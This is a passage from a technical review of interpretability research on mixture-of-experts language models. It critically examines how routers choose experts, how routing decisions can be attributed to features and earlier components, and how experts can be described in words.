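Wang, Xu and colleagues then looked for a "standing committee" in each layer. They kept experts that ranked in the top k in more than 80% of domains, and from these chose those that best combined a high average rank with little variation between domains. The committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight.

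Using only the last token is a serious weakness. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same cue, such as "Answer:". If these prompts did, the study compared the same token, in the same format and just before the same kind of output, in every domain. Overlap could then be high even if medical and legal terms in the questions were routed completely differently. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* shows how much format can matter. Samples in the same format shared more than 60% of their most important neurons, while multiple-choice and free-form samples of the same kind of content shared only 35%.

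The concentration of routing weight looks less striking for the same reason. Wang, Xu and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and close to 1 when one expert receives almost everything. If a router always chose the same k of N experts and weighted them equally, the coefficient would be

1 − k/N

If a router always selected the same experts and weighted them equally, the value would be 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3. The measured values were only slightly higher, at 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947. Likewise, the four-expert committee received 70.5% of the weight in a model that selects six experts per token. Four experts that were always selected and equally weighted would receive 67%. These figures mainly reflect that the router repeatedly chose nearly the same experts for these final tokens.

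To check that the result didn't depend on multiple-choice questions, Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite with web text in ten languages. They again found small committees with large shares of the weight, but most of the members were different. In the 14 layers for which they list both committees, only eight of the 32 experts on the MMLU committees also appear on the web-text committees, and in six of those layers the two committees share no members. Slightly more stable experts may have displaced some that were still used often. Even so, it is hard to call the committees independent of domain when they change this much with the kind of text.

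When Wang, Xu and colleagues analysed individual tokens in OLMoE and Qwen3, they found that words such as "Which", "What", "the" and "in" repeatedly went to the same committee members in several domains, while technical terms spread over many experts. They interpret the committee as a controller for reasoning and syntax. The token analysis suggests a more modest conclusion, because a router that used only token IDs would also send common words to the same experts in every domain. *What Gets Activated* (2026) reports a similar division, in which some experts respond to question words such as "what" and "how" and others to specialised words such as "revolution" and "treaty".

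Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite one layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this cut the share of correct answers from 39% to 12% or less and raised the share of questions without an answer from 3% to more than a third. These experts clearly matter to the model, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with blocking other experts that are used equally often, so the experiment doesn't show that committee members have a special role.

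### Task and overall meaning

Routing over a whole prompt can reveal the task. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, gave OLMoE 80 prompts, 20 each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions, and generated 32 tokens for each. For each prompt, he recorded the share of selections that went to each of the 64 experts in each of the 16 layers, 1,024 shares in total. A logistic regression trained on these shares identified the task for 92.5% of unseen prompts, compared with 25% by chance. The shares had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between prompts for the same task and 0.62 between prompts for different tasks. The difference between tasks was largest around layer 13.

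Avinash compared these results with shuffled expert assignments and with random balanced routing. Both comparisons show that the pattern isn't an accident of load balancing, but neither tests whether it comes from differences in vocabulary. Code contains brackets and indentation, and stories contain names and past-tense verbs, so a classifier that only counted tokens would probably do very well on these four tasks. Replacing each token's routing with that of the same token in another prompt would show how much of the 92.5% depends on context.

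Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, used routing to represent the meaning of a text. An embedding in this sense is a list of numbers for a whole text, constructed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They took the router's softmax probabilities for the last token in every layer and joined them together. For OLMoE, this gives 16 × 64 = 1,024 numbers. They compared this list with a more common embedding, the last token's hidden state in the final layer, and also combined the two by adding their similarity scores:

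similarity = cos(hidden states) + α · cos(routing weights)

where α sets the influence of routing. They tested all three on 20 datasets from MTEB, a benchmark of tasks such as classifying texts, grouping them and judging whether two sentences mean the same. The table shows average scores out of 100. In the rows with a prompt, they inserted each text into a template that asked for its meaning in one word.

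| Model | Prompt | Hidden state | Routing weights | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | No | 35.4 | 35.9 | 43.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | No | 35.2 | 29.5 | 42.3 |
| OLMoE | No | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.7 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | Yes | 42.3 | 44.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Yes | 51.7 | 42.1 | 55.0 |
| OLMoE | Yes | 53.7 | 42.4 | 55.2 |

Combining routing weights with the hidden state gave the best average every time. With the prompt, the gain was large for DeepSeekMoE but small for OLMoE, whose hidden state already did well on its own. Li and Zhou describe routing weights and hidden states as complementary. Each router computes its scores from the state in its own layer, so this doesn't mean that routing contains information absent from the model's states. The routing weights come from every layer, while the hidden state comes only from the last, so some of the gain may come from adding information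 from earlier layers. However, averaging the hidden states of all layers didn't help DeepSeekMoE. On five sets of sentence pairs, this method scored 55.0, compared with 60.4 for the last layer alone, 61.2 for routing weights and 71.8 for the best combination.

The results with the prompt largely avoid the vocabulary problem. The template ends with the same words for every text, so the last token is always the same, and any difference in its routing must come from earlier tokens. If routing depended only on the token ID, every text would have the same embedding. The scores are therefore good evidence that routing weights respond to the content of the preceding text. They are weaker evidence of which experts the router selects, because the embedding includes the probabilities of experts it does not select.

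Information about which words occurred earlier in the text could be enough to explain how well routing weights perform. Li and Zhou list benchmark results for GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. GloVe's average score was 45.9, higher than that of routing weights alone in all three models. For judging sentence similarity, GloVe scored 60.5, while routing weights with the prompt scored between 51.7 and 59.5.

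Li and Zhou also found that routing weights depend less on the choice of prompt than hidden states do. They tested DeepSeekMoE with nine prompts, including ones that asked about a sentence's sentiment, style or grammatical complexity. Similarity scores for the same sentence pairs had an average correlation between prompts of 0.63 when computed from routing weights and 0.52 when computed from hidden states. Routing weights also gave more accurate similarity scores on average, and their accuracy varied less. This stability is useful for a general representation of meaning. But two sentences can have the same sentiment and very different styles, so an embedding meant to capture the property a prompt asks about should change with the prompt. The final hidden state changes more partly because the model uses it to predict the answer.

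Sentences with the same words in a different order would test whether routing reflects more than which words came earlier. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" differ in meaning, while "The man was bitten by the dog" means the same as the first. If the last token's routing weights were closer between the first sentence and its passive version than between the two sentences with identical words, and this held for many such examples, the router would be responding to who did what to whom.

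## Attributing a single routing decision to features and earlier components

Statistics over many texts describe which tokens an expert tends to receive, but they don't explain why the router chose that expert for a particular token. Because the router is linear, that choice can be broken down by how much each part of the hidden state contributed to it. If the hidden state is written as a sum of parts, each expert's score is the sum of the parts' scores, and the gap between two experts' scores splits up the same way. The parts can be sparse autoencoder features, which describe what the state contains, or the outputs of earlier components, which show where its contents came from.

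### Splitting a margin into features

A sparse autoencoder approximates the hidden state as a sum of features, each with a strength z_f and a direction d_f. Adding the error ε, the part that the reconstruction misses, makes the sum exact:

h = b_pre + Σ z_f d_f + ε

Suppose the router selects one expert per token, and expert a beat the runner-up, expert b. The routing margin is then

s_a − s_b = Σ z_f d_f · (w_a − w_b) + ε · (w_a − w_b) + c

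where c combines the autoencoder's constant b_pre with any router biases. For a given pair of experts, c is the same for every token.

In the following invented example, c is zero and three features are active.

| Part of the hidden state | Adds to score of a | Adds to score of b | Adds to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical term | 3.2 | 1.2 | +2.0 |
| Past tense | 0.3 | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Start of a list | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
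| Error | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Total | 4.2 | 3.5 | +0.7 |

Removing the medical feature changes the margin from 0.7 to −1.3, so the router no longer chooses expert a. Removing the list feature lowers the margin only to 0.6, so the router still chooses expert a. Removing the past-tense feature raises the margin to 1.9.

The explanation depends on which expert one compares with a. A feature that adds 3 to both scores contributes nothing to the margin between a and b, although it may be the reason both beat a third expert. One also can't tell from the margin which expert would replace a if a feature were removed. If a third expert had a score of 3.0, none of it from the medical feature, it would beat b's 2.3 once that feature was removed. When the router selects several experts, b is the highest-scoring expert it doesn't select. An experimenter then has to recompute all the scores, because removing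 a feature may lower another selected expert's score even more than a's, in which case a keeps its place.

A feature's strength is a poor predictor of its contribution to a routing decision, because only the part of its direction that Ye and colleagues call router-visible contributes. A very strong feature can contribute nothing if its direction has no router-visible part.

### Selecting features by approximate ablation

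Ablating a feature means removing it and observing the effect. In the gpt-oss-20b autoencoders that Lasy and colleagues used, about 128 features are active on each token, so a million tokens would require about 128 million separate ablations. Their method, RouterInterp, estimates the effects from gradients instead. It starts with a margin for every expert i, selected or not:

mᵢ(x) = sᵢ − τᵢ

Here τᵢ is the k-th highest score among the other experts, which expert i must exceed to be selected. The gradient ∇mᵢ shows how fast this margin changes as the state x moves in each direction. Feature f's estimated contribution is its strength times the slope along its direction:

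c_if = z_f d_f · ∇mᵢ(x)

Removing the feature should lower the margin by about c_if. If the router acts directly on x, the gradient is the difference between two router rows, and c_if equals the feature's term in the sum above. If normalisation or attention comes between the features and the router, c_if is only a linear estimate.

To find the features that matter to an expert in general, RouterInterp averages the positive contributions, written c⁺, over tokens:

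S_if = E[c⁺_if | i selected] − E[c⁺_if | i not selected]

The subtraction lowers the rank of features that support an expert just as strongly when it isn't selected. RouterInterp then assigns each feature to at most one expert, usually the one for which S_if is highest, and keeps the top 45 features per expert. The resulting lists emphasise what distinguishes the experts, but they are incomplete as explanations because gpt-oss-20b selects four experts per token and one feature can support several of them.

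Lasy and colleagues compared this gradient score with two simpler ones. One measures how much stronger a feature is when the expert is selected, and the other measures how closely the feature's direction matches the expert's router row. They trained classifiers on the features each method selected, and the gradient score gave the best predictions in all five layers tested. Matching directions worked worst with small sets of features, perhaps because it doesn't account for how strong a feature is or how much it helps rival experts. With large sets, the three methods performed similarly. Accuracy improved only slowly beyond about 50 features per expert, which suggests that many features carry overlapping information about routing.

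### How well features predict routing

Lasy and colleagues also trained classifiers on all the active features, using one logistic regression per expert and one million tokens in total. They compared these classifiers with token-based lookup tables and with classifiers given other sparse descriptions of the same state. One description kept the 128 most active entries of the state. Another did the same after rotating the state onto its principal components, the directions in which it varies most. The table shows macro-F1 for gpt-oss-20b.

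| Information used | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.472 | 0.442 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.369 |
| Current and previous token | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.356 | 0.406 | 0.411 |
| Principal components | 0.544 | 0.623 | 0.536 | 0.494 | 0.366 |
| Entries of the state | 0.519 | 0.638 | 0.586 | 0.559 | 0.630 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.439 | 0.789 |

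The token rows are relevant to the dispute over context. Each expert processes one token in eight on average, so predicting "selected" every time would score at most 0.22. In gpt-oss-20b, predictions from the current token score much higher than that at layer 4 but only slightly higher at layer 12, and adding the previous token helps a little. Routing in the model's middle layers therefore depends mostly on something other than these two tokens. OLMoE's routing is easier to predict from the token. At layer 11, the current token scores 0.564 and autoencoder features score 0.740.

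The features' advantage over the other sparse descriptions is harder to interpret. All three classifiers receive 128 active numbers per token, but the autoencoder chooses them from 131,072 features, while the state has only 2,880 entries. The feature classifier therefore has about 45 times as many weights per expert, and the list of active features can itself convey much more information. Comparing the autoencoder with a random dictionary of the same size would show how much of the gain comes from learning good features.

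Even a perfect dictionary might not reach a score of 1 here, because the autoencoders represent the residual stream before the layer's attention step, while the router also receives what attention adds in that layer.

At layer 16, the features do worse than the plain entries of the state. Lasy and colleagues attribute this to poor reconstruction, since the autoencoder there misses 19.1% of the state's variance, the most of any layer. A second autoencoder for that layer, which keeps 64 features, supports their explanation, since it misses more of the variance (23.2%) and scores only 0.297. But reconstruction quality doesn't explain the differences between the other layers, since layer 4 has by far the best reconstruction, missing only 3.7% of the variance, and the second-lowest score.

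### Tracing the choice to earlier components

The residual stream is already a sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier attention heads and experts. Using these as the parts gives a split with no reconstruction error. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, work it out for four models. If a component's output is u, it adds

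wᵢ · (γ ⊙ u) / RMS(x)

to expert i's score, where γ contains the learned normalisation weights, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and RMS(x) is the root mean square of the whole stream. An attention head's output is itself a weighted sum over tokens, so one can also calculate how much each earlier word contributed through that head.

In an invented example, a router sends "bank" in "She sat on the river bank" to expert a with a margin of 0.7 over expert b. The token's own embedding favours b, contributing −0.5 to the margin. Earlier experts contribute +0.2 and attention contributes +1.0, of which +0.9 comes from one head's attention to "river". Without that +0.9, the margin would be −0.2 and the router would choose b.

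To measure a component's influence on a layer's routing, Li, Zhang and colleagues use the variance of the scores it gives to the N experts:

Var = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²

A component that adds the same amount to every expert's score has zero variance across experts and can't affect the ranking. But a component can have high variance without carrying information about the input. For example, one that adds 5 to only expert 1's score on every token acts as a fixed bias.

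They ran up to 5,000 web texts, cut to 32 tokens each, through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral. Their main results leave out the first token, which behaves differently. In OLMoE, the embedding strongly influences the first two routers, but this influence then falls quickly. An attention layer mostly affects the router right after it. From the fifth layer onwards, the outputs of earlier experts usually have more influence than those of attention. The patterns were similar for mathematical text.

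The embedding's declining influence fits the evidence that token identity matters most in early layers. Context can still affect routing even though attention has little direct influence, because experts process states that already contain context and pass some of it on. The texts were also too short to show the effect of long contexts.

A few experts strongly influence later routers. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 influence routing most around layer 6, while the influence of expert 30 in layer 2 grows until the last layer. In Qwen3, expert 92 in layer 2 has the most influence on nearly all later layers. It is one of the super experts that cause the first token's massive activations, but Li, Zhang and colleagues found its influence on routing at other tokens. Some super experts have little influence on routing, such as one in DeepSeek-V2-Lite that ranks 55th of the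 64 experts in its layer.

A test of whether variance reflects real influence deleted each layer-1 expert's contribution from the scores in layers 5, 10 and 15 of OLMoE and measured how far the original top eight experts moved in the ranking. Deleting expert 9's contribution moved them by far the most. Across all the layer-1 experts, variance and movement had rank correlations of 0.60, 0.71 and 0.58 in the three layers. The test mainly validates variance as a summary of the arithmetic, because it deletes terms from a sum without rerunning the model. It also counts movement within the top eight, even if the router still selects the same experts.

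A second experiment changed the computation by replacing the output of expert 9 in layer 1 with zeros. This also removed most of layer 4's influence on later routers. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14 in layer 4. Zeroing the output of another influential layer-1 expert had no such effect. Splitting the final scores would show expert 14's contribution but not its dependence on expert 9.

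They also traced OLMoE's routing to particular words in sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then say that John gives something to the other person. The text stops just before the recipient's name, so the next word should be "Mary". Several attention heads in layers 12 and 13 help the model predict the name. At the last word, these heads' attention to "Mary" influenced the last router noticeably more than their attention to the first "John" did. The last router therefore also receives information used to predict the next word, as one would expect if late routing follows the upcoming output.

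*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also links attention heads to experts, reporting a correlation of 0.68 between the two. The paper interprets this as attention guiding the choice of expert. The correlation alone can't establish that, since both could respond to the same property of the text. Calculating a head's contribution to the margin is a more direct way to measure its effect on the choice.

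An expert selected by an earlier router may still have little influence on a later routing decision. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a selected expert may return a vector close to zero, and they measure an expert's activity by the length of its weighted output, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖. The expert's effect on later routing also depends on the direction of that output.

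An attribution can combine features and components by splitting each earlier expert's output into features. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained a separate dictionary of 512 features for each of the 128 experts in one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs, compared with 38.7% when they shuffled the pairing of experts and dictionaries for every text. Any explanation built on these dictionaries would leave nearly half the variance in its error term. Bistras and Johnson haven't tested whether the features are meaningful to people or have the expected causal effects.

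### Where attributions can go wrong

Removing one part of the residual stream changes how normalisation scales all the others. In a router without biases, the −1.3 in the medical example might become −1.5, but expert b would still outscore a. In a router with biases, such as gpt-oss-20b's, this rescaling can make the predicted winner wrong.

The error term can determine which expert is selected when the scores are close. If the past-tense feature in the example contributed −2.0 instead of −1.2, the three features together would favour expert a by 0.1, but the error of −0.2 would make the router select b. Overall reconstruction quality is a poor guide to this risk. An autoencoder is trained to minimise squared error over the whole state, which favours high-variance directions, whereas Wang and colleagues found that a router's lower-ranked choices depend on low-variance directions. A better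 check would be to run the router on the reconstructed state and count how often it selects the same experts.

The features also depend on the dictionary. A larger dictionary might split the medical feature into three, for anatomy, diseases and drugs. If all three were active and contributed about 0.67 each, removing any one would leave a margin of 0.03 and the same choice, even though removing all three would change it. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) note in *Mixture of Wide Experts* that a useful dictionary need not be a unique or complete description of the model. Lasy and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders suit routing especially well, because a linear router can only use information that is available linearly. This supports attributing the decision to directions, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular dictionary has found the right ones.

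Tracing a choice further back, to the words of the input, adds another difficulty because earlier routers switch experts abruptly. Integrated gradients, a common method for this kind of attribution, gradually changes the input from a blank baseline to the real text and adds up the gradients along the way. For a smooth function, the contributions add up to the total change in the output. But if the output rises steadily by 0.4 along the path and also jumps by 1.0 when an earlier router switches experts, the gradients add up to only 0.4, while the total change is 1.4.

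Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found such a gap when explaining OLMoE's next-token predictions for 120 questions. Keeping the selected experts fixed along the path made the gap much smaller. However, fixing the experts also excludes any influence a word has by changing an earlier router's choice, which may be the influence a researcher studying routing wants to measure.

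For these reasons, an attribution should be treated as a hypothesis and tested by ablation. Deleting a feature's term from the scores only repeats the arithmetic behind the attribution. A stronger test removes the feature in an earlier layer and reruns the rest of the model, so that other components can compensate. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used ablation to study sentences in which GPT-2, a dense model, must choose between two names. Ablating a single feature linked to the correct name lowered the model's preference for that name by an average of 0.67, from an initial 3.71. Yet the model still chose correctly 98% of the time after 15 such features were removed, so the features contributed to the choice but weren't necessary for it. Routing could be similarly robust, given how much the features that predict it overlap.

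### Routers designed to be readable

Some researchers have tried to make routing easier to explain by changing the model. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak give each expert a learned vector called an anchor and score it by

sᵢ = τ cos(h, aᵢ)

where τ is a learned scale shared by all the experts. They argue that this makes every choice traceable to the similarity between a token and an anchor.

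In the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews", the router's main expert for "film" often receives "film" and "movie", and its main expert for "December" receives other months. Other choices are less clear. The main expert for "1995" mostly receives "Tri", "cost" and "red", and the one for "positive" receives "is", "Bell" and "Mah". The similarity score explains these choices only in that it is the number the router compared.

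An ordinary router is nearly as transparent as a cosine router. An anchor is the same kind of vector as a router row, and anyone can calculate the cosine similarity between a row and a hidden state. The main difference is that with cosine routing, an expert can't score higher by having a longer vector. Scores can be split into features in both designs.

Cosine routing predicts text about as well as linear routing. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained small models with 256 experts per layer, using three random seeds for each design. When training began with one expert per token and later moved to four, perplexity was 12.57 with cosine routing and 12.45 with a linear router. When it began with two, cosine routing had the lower perplexity, 12.52 compared with 12.57. Cosine routing needs about three times as much computation for the routing step, which is a small part of the total, but some training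 runs were noticeably slower. Three language models graded the coherence of the tokens that each expert received, and their grades did not differ significantly between the designs.

Other designs make the experts' work easier to interpret, rather than the router's choice. In the model that Mankash and colleagues built, each expert in a layer writes to its own single entry of the layer's output. A later router's score then contains one simple term for each earlier expert, at least until attention and other layers mix the entries. On a measure of how specifically a description fits an entry, the design scored 0.523, compared with 0.268 for a standard MoE. But its prediction loss was 2.417, compared with 2.22 for the standard MoE and 2.452 for a dense model, so it kept only about 15% of the standard MoE's improvement over the dense model. The standard MoE also had more parameters and used 3.3%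 more computation per token.

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) instead designed a router that encourages sparse activity inside the experts. In a model that selects two of eight experts, it reduced the number of active units from about 313 to 166. Some units respond to recognisable patterns, such as currency symbols before numbers. Having fewer active units leaves fewer terms to examine when tracing an expert's contribution to a later routing choice.

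Using more experts may also make routing easier to interpret, since each expert then has fewer kinds of input to cover. Lasy and colleagues cite evidence of this effect with very large numbers of experts, but they note that it takes more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computation. Splitting an ordinary router's scores into features avoids this inefficiency because it leaves the model unchanged.

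## Describing in words what an expert is chosen for

Splitting a routing margin into features explains a single routing choice. Describing an expert as a whole requires finding what the tokens sent to it have in common. Those tokens may share one subject, cover several unrelated subjects, or have nothing in common that a person would recognise.

### One domain or a union of unrelated ones

Text contains far more narrow categories than a layer has experts, so some categories must share an expert. Lasy and colleagues call these categories micro-domains and give two accounts of how they share experts.

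Under the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, related micro-domains go to the same expert. An expert that handles anatomy would also handle diseases and medical procedures, and "medical text" would describe it well. Under the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, named after superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, each expert handles a collection of unrelated micro-domains and can only be described by listing them. Lasy and colleagues found one expert that responds to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

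Evidence that an expert matters to one domain doesn't show which of these accounts is right, because they differ on what else the expert does. In ten models, *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* found at least one expert whose activation improved answers to mathematics questions, with gains over the unmodified model of 3% to 45%. Such an expert could also have many functions unrelated to mathematics.

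### Interference between features

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect unrelated micro-domains to share an expert. One is that unrelated features rarely get in each other's way. Suppose an expert represents two features along directions of length 1 whose dot product is c. When it reads the strength of the first feature, it gets

z₁ + cz₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the two strengths. The error cz₂ appears only when both features are active on the same token. If that happens on a share p of tokens and z₂ is always the same when active, the average squared error is pc²z₂². Injuries and electronic components almost never occur together, so p is tiny and their directions can overlap at little cost. Anatomy and disease occur together more often, so the expert would have to keep their directions further apart.

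Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested part of this reasoning in toy models that compress a list of artificial features and then rebuild it. They compared a dense model with six hidden dimensions to an MoE with three experts of two dimensions each. The two represented a similar number of features, ten and eight respectively. Any two features could interfere in the dense model, but only features in the same expert could interfere in the MoE. At a fixed total size, models with more experts packed fewer features into each dimension. The dense models rebuilt the input slightly more accurately.

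These results confirm that splitting features between experts reduces interference, but they don't show which features a router would group together. The artificial features switch on and off independently, so no pair is more closely related than any other. Chaudhari and colleagues report that experts organise around "coherent" features if the router starts out aligned with chosen features, but coherence here is unrelated to meaning. With an ordinary random start, 461 of 1,000 experts didn't represent any feature without substantial overlap.

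Most of these toy models send each input to one expert. If two features are active on the same token and belong to different experts, the token reaches only one of those experts, and the other feature goes unprocessed. This favors assigning features that often occur together to the same expert. The argument for separating them is stronger in models such as gpt-oss-20b, where four experts process each token.

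A linear router must give similar scores to similar hidden states, which favours sending related inputs to the same expert. Related inputs may also need the same processing, which one expert could learn once for all of them. But the fixed tables of Roller and colleagues worked better when they assigned similar tokens to different experts, which suggests that similar inputs compete for an expert's capacity.

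### Load balancing on small batches

The other argument concerns how training balances the load between experts. Suppose a layer has two experts and a batch contains one text about code and one about mathematics, equally long. If the router confidently sends all the code to expert 1 and all the mathematics to expert 2, the load-balancing term over the whole batch is 1, which indicates perfect balance. If the training software computes the term for each text separately, the same routing scores 2 on both, the worst possible value. To reach 1 on each text, the router has to send part of each subject to each expert.

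Training on large batches, as OLMoE's developers did, may not prevent this. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most open-source training frameworks compute the balancing term within micro-batches, the small slices that each group of processors handles, and then average the results. A micro-batch often holds only a few sequences, usually from one domain. The size of the whole batch can therefore be a poor guide to how strictly a model had to balance its experts.

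Qiu and colleagues trained models that differed only in how much text the balancing term covered. When it covered a micro-batch, experts were selected about equally often on different kinds of text, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. When it covered the whole batch, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most used experts, and these hardly overlapped with the experts used for code.

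Broader balancing also improved prediction. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 8.167 with balancing over four sequences to 8.038 with balancing over 512. To test whether the larger number of tokens caused this, Qiu and colleagues computed the balancing term on a random sample from the whole batch that was no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was almost as low, at 8.041, so the variety of the text matters more than the amount.

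*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar result. It compares two models with 16 billion parameters, one that balanced its load with an auxiliary loss and one that did so without. The model without the loss had more specialised experts on three domains of the Pile. The report attributes this to balancing over a batch, which doesn't force an even load within each sequence.

The training argument therefore has good experimental support as an explanation of why experts don't specialise by subject. But an expert's inputs can still be related. In the two-text example, one expert could process the symbols in both texts and the other could process the words. The load would be balanced within each text, and each expert would still handle one kind of token. Qiu and colleagues suggest that micro-batch balancing helps explain why researchers have mostly found token-level patterns.

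If the argument is right, an expert's inputs should be more or less mixed depending on how the model's developers balanced the load across experts. Researchers could test this by comparing the features of experts in the two kinds of model that Qiu and colleagues trained.

### Eleven clusters of meaning

To measure how varied an expert's inputs are, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predict its selection, identified with the attribution method described earlier. They had a language model describe each feature from the texts that activated it most strongly. They then converted the descriptions into vectors with a sentence-embedding model, sorted them into about 50 clusters, and counted how many clusters each expert's features occupied.

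If every expert served one domain, they argue, the count would be 1. If features had nothing to do with one another, it would be close to the number expected when 20 features fall at random into 50 equally large clusters:

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The average was 11.3 at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert's features are far more varied than a single cluster but clearly more alike than a random selection. On a scale where random assignment is 0% and a single cluster is 100%, gpt-oss-20b is at 34% and OLMoE at 37%. Lasy and colleagues describe the counts as "slightly below" random, which understates how alike the features are.

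The random figure is uncertain because real clusters are unlikely to be equally large. In an extreme case, if one cluster held 40% of the features and the others shared the rest equally, random assignment would fill only 11.7 clusters, and the observed counts would look almost random. Shuffling the actual features among the experts and counting again would give the right baseline.

The single-domain figure is too strict. Medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, with anatomy in one and drugs in another, but the count doesn't distinguish related clusters like these from unrelated ones, such as drugs and diodes. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert. An expert that shares a subject with others may lose some of those features to them and be left with less typical ones, which would raise its count. Measuring the average distance between the descriptions of an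 expert's features would at least show how closely related its clusters are.

A high count could also mean that the router groups inputs arbitrarily. Lasy and colleagues reply that MoE models perform well, so their routing can't be that inefficient. But Roller and colleagues' models also performed well with random routing tables, so good performance doesn't rule out arbitrary grouping.

Lasy and colleagues also compared the texts that experts receive. They ran about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile through gpt-oss-20b and divided each part's share of an expert's tokens by that part's share of all tokens. A few experts received far more than a proportional share of GitHub code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1 in early, middle and late layers. This is good evidence against the idea that each expert specializes in one source of text. They acknowledge that it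 doesn't rule out specialization in domains that cut across the sources, such as grammatical constructions.

### From features to a written description

Lasy and colleagues built their description method, RouterInterp, on the assumption that an expert has many separate jobs. It has four steps.

1. It selects the 45 features that contribute most specifically to the expert's selection.
2. For each feature, it collects passages where the feature is active and the router chose the expert, and others where the feature is active but the router chose different experts.
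3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, receives these passages grouped by feature. It writes one description, merging features with the same pattern and keeping distinct patterns separate.
4. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, uses the description to predict routing on unseen passages. For each expert it judges 15 passages with at least one token routed to the expert and 85 with none.

The routed tokens are highlighted in the 15 positive passages, and random tokens are highlighted in the 85 negative ones. The model rates from 0 to 4 how well at least one highlighted token, in context, fits the description. A rating of 2 or more counts as a prediction that the router chose the expert.

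The description of expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b lists four contexts: "Physical trauma and medical conditions", with "bruised" and "blister" among the examples; "Technical and structured writing"; "Brand and term suffixes"; and "Electronic components", including "diode" and "resistor". Three of these are specific enough to be wrong about a given token. "Technical and structured writing" covers code, mathematics, law, science and punctuation, and would fit a large share of the Pile. The instructions to Claude had warned against catch-all phrases such as "technical text".

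The table compares RouterInterp with simpler methods by F1, averaged over experts and layers. F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of positive passages that the method finds. Lasy and colleagues tested some of the methods only on gpt-oss-20b.

| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
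| List of frequent token pairs | 0.313 | – |
| Description written from frequent tokens | 0.352 | – |
| Description written from frequent token pairs | 0.417 | – |
| Description written from passages with the highest router scores | 0.417 | – |
| Description written from passages where the expert's output is strongest | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| Description written from passages grouped by feature (RouterInterp) | 0.492 | 0.602 |

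RouterInterp had the highest score in every layer tested, but the token lists are a weak baseline. A list counts as predicting the expert if any highlighted token is on it, so one common word can trigger a prediction. Predicting "chosen" for every passage would score 0.26, and the lists barely improve on that. The descriptions, which scored 0.417, are a fairer comparison, and RouterInterp scored 18% higher than they did.

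Precision and recall show how the other descriptions fail. Those written from token pairs had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.59, and those written from whole passages had 0.30 and 0.81. Lasy and colleagues interpret the token-pair descriptions as too narrow and the whole-passage descriptions as too broad, as they would expect if an expert had several unrelated functions. A writer who sees a mixed set of passages either describes the most common pattern or writes something vague. A version of RouterInterp with 64 active features per token had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. Both are higher than with token pairs, but compared with whole passages, precision is higher and recall is lower.

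Grouping by feature may not be the only reason for the improvement, because using more features also means more evidence and a longer description. Scores rose steadily as the number of features increased from one to 45, though beyond 25 features, about 90 extra tokens of description raised the score by only about 0.03. To isolate the effect of grouping by feature, one could give Claude the same number of passages in random groups and allow a description of the same length.

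The negative passages make the task easier than predicting ordinary routing, because none of their tokens go to the expert. Each expert receives one token in eight, so if the router chose independently for each token, only 1.4% of 32-token passages would avoid a given expert. Real choices are clustered, which makes such passages more common, but they are still likely to be unusually far from the expert's usual material. A description could separate them from the positive passages by subject without explaining why the router chose the expert for one word and not the next.

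### Experts as specialists in narrow operations

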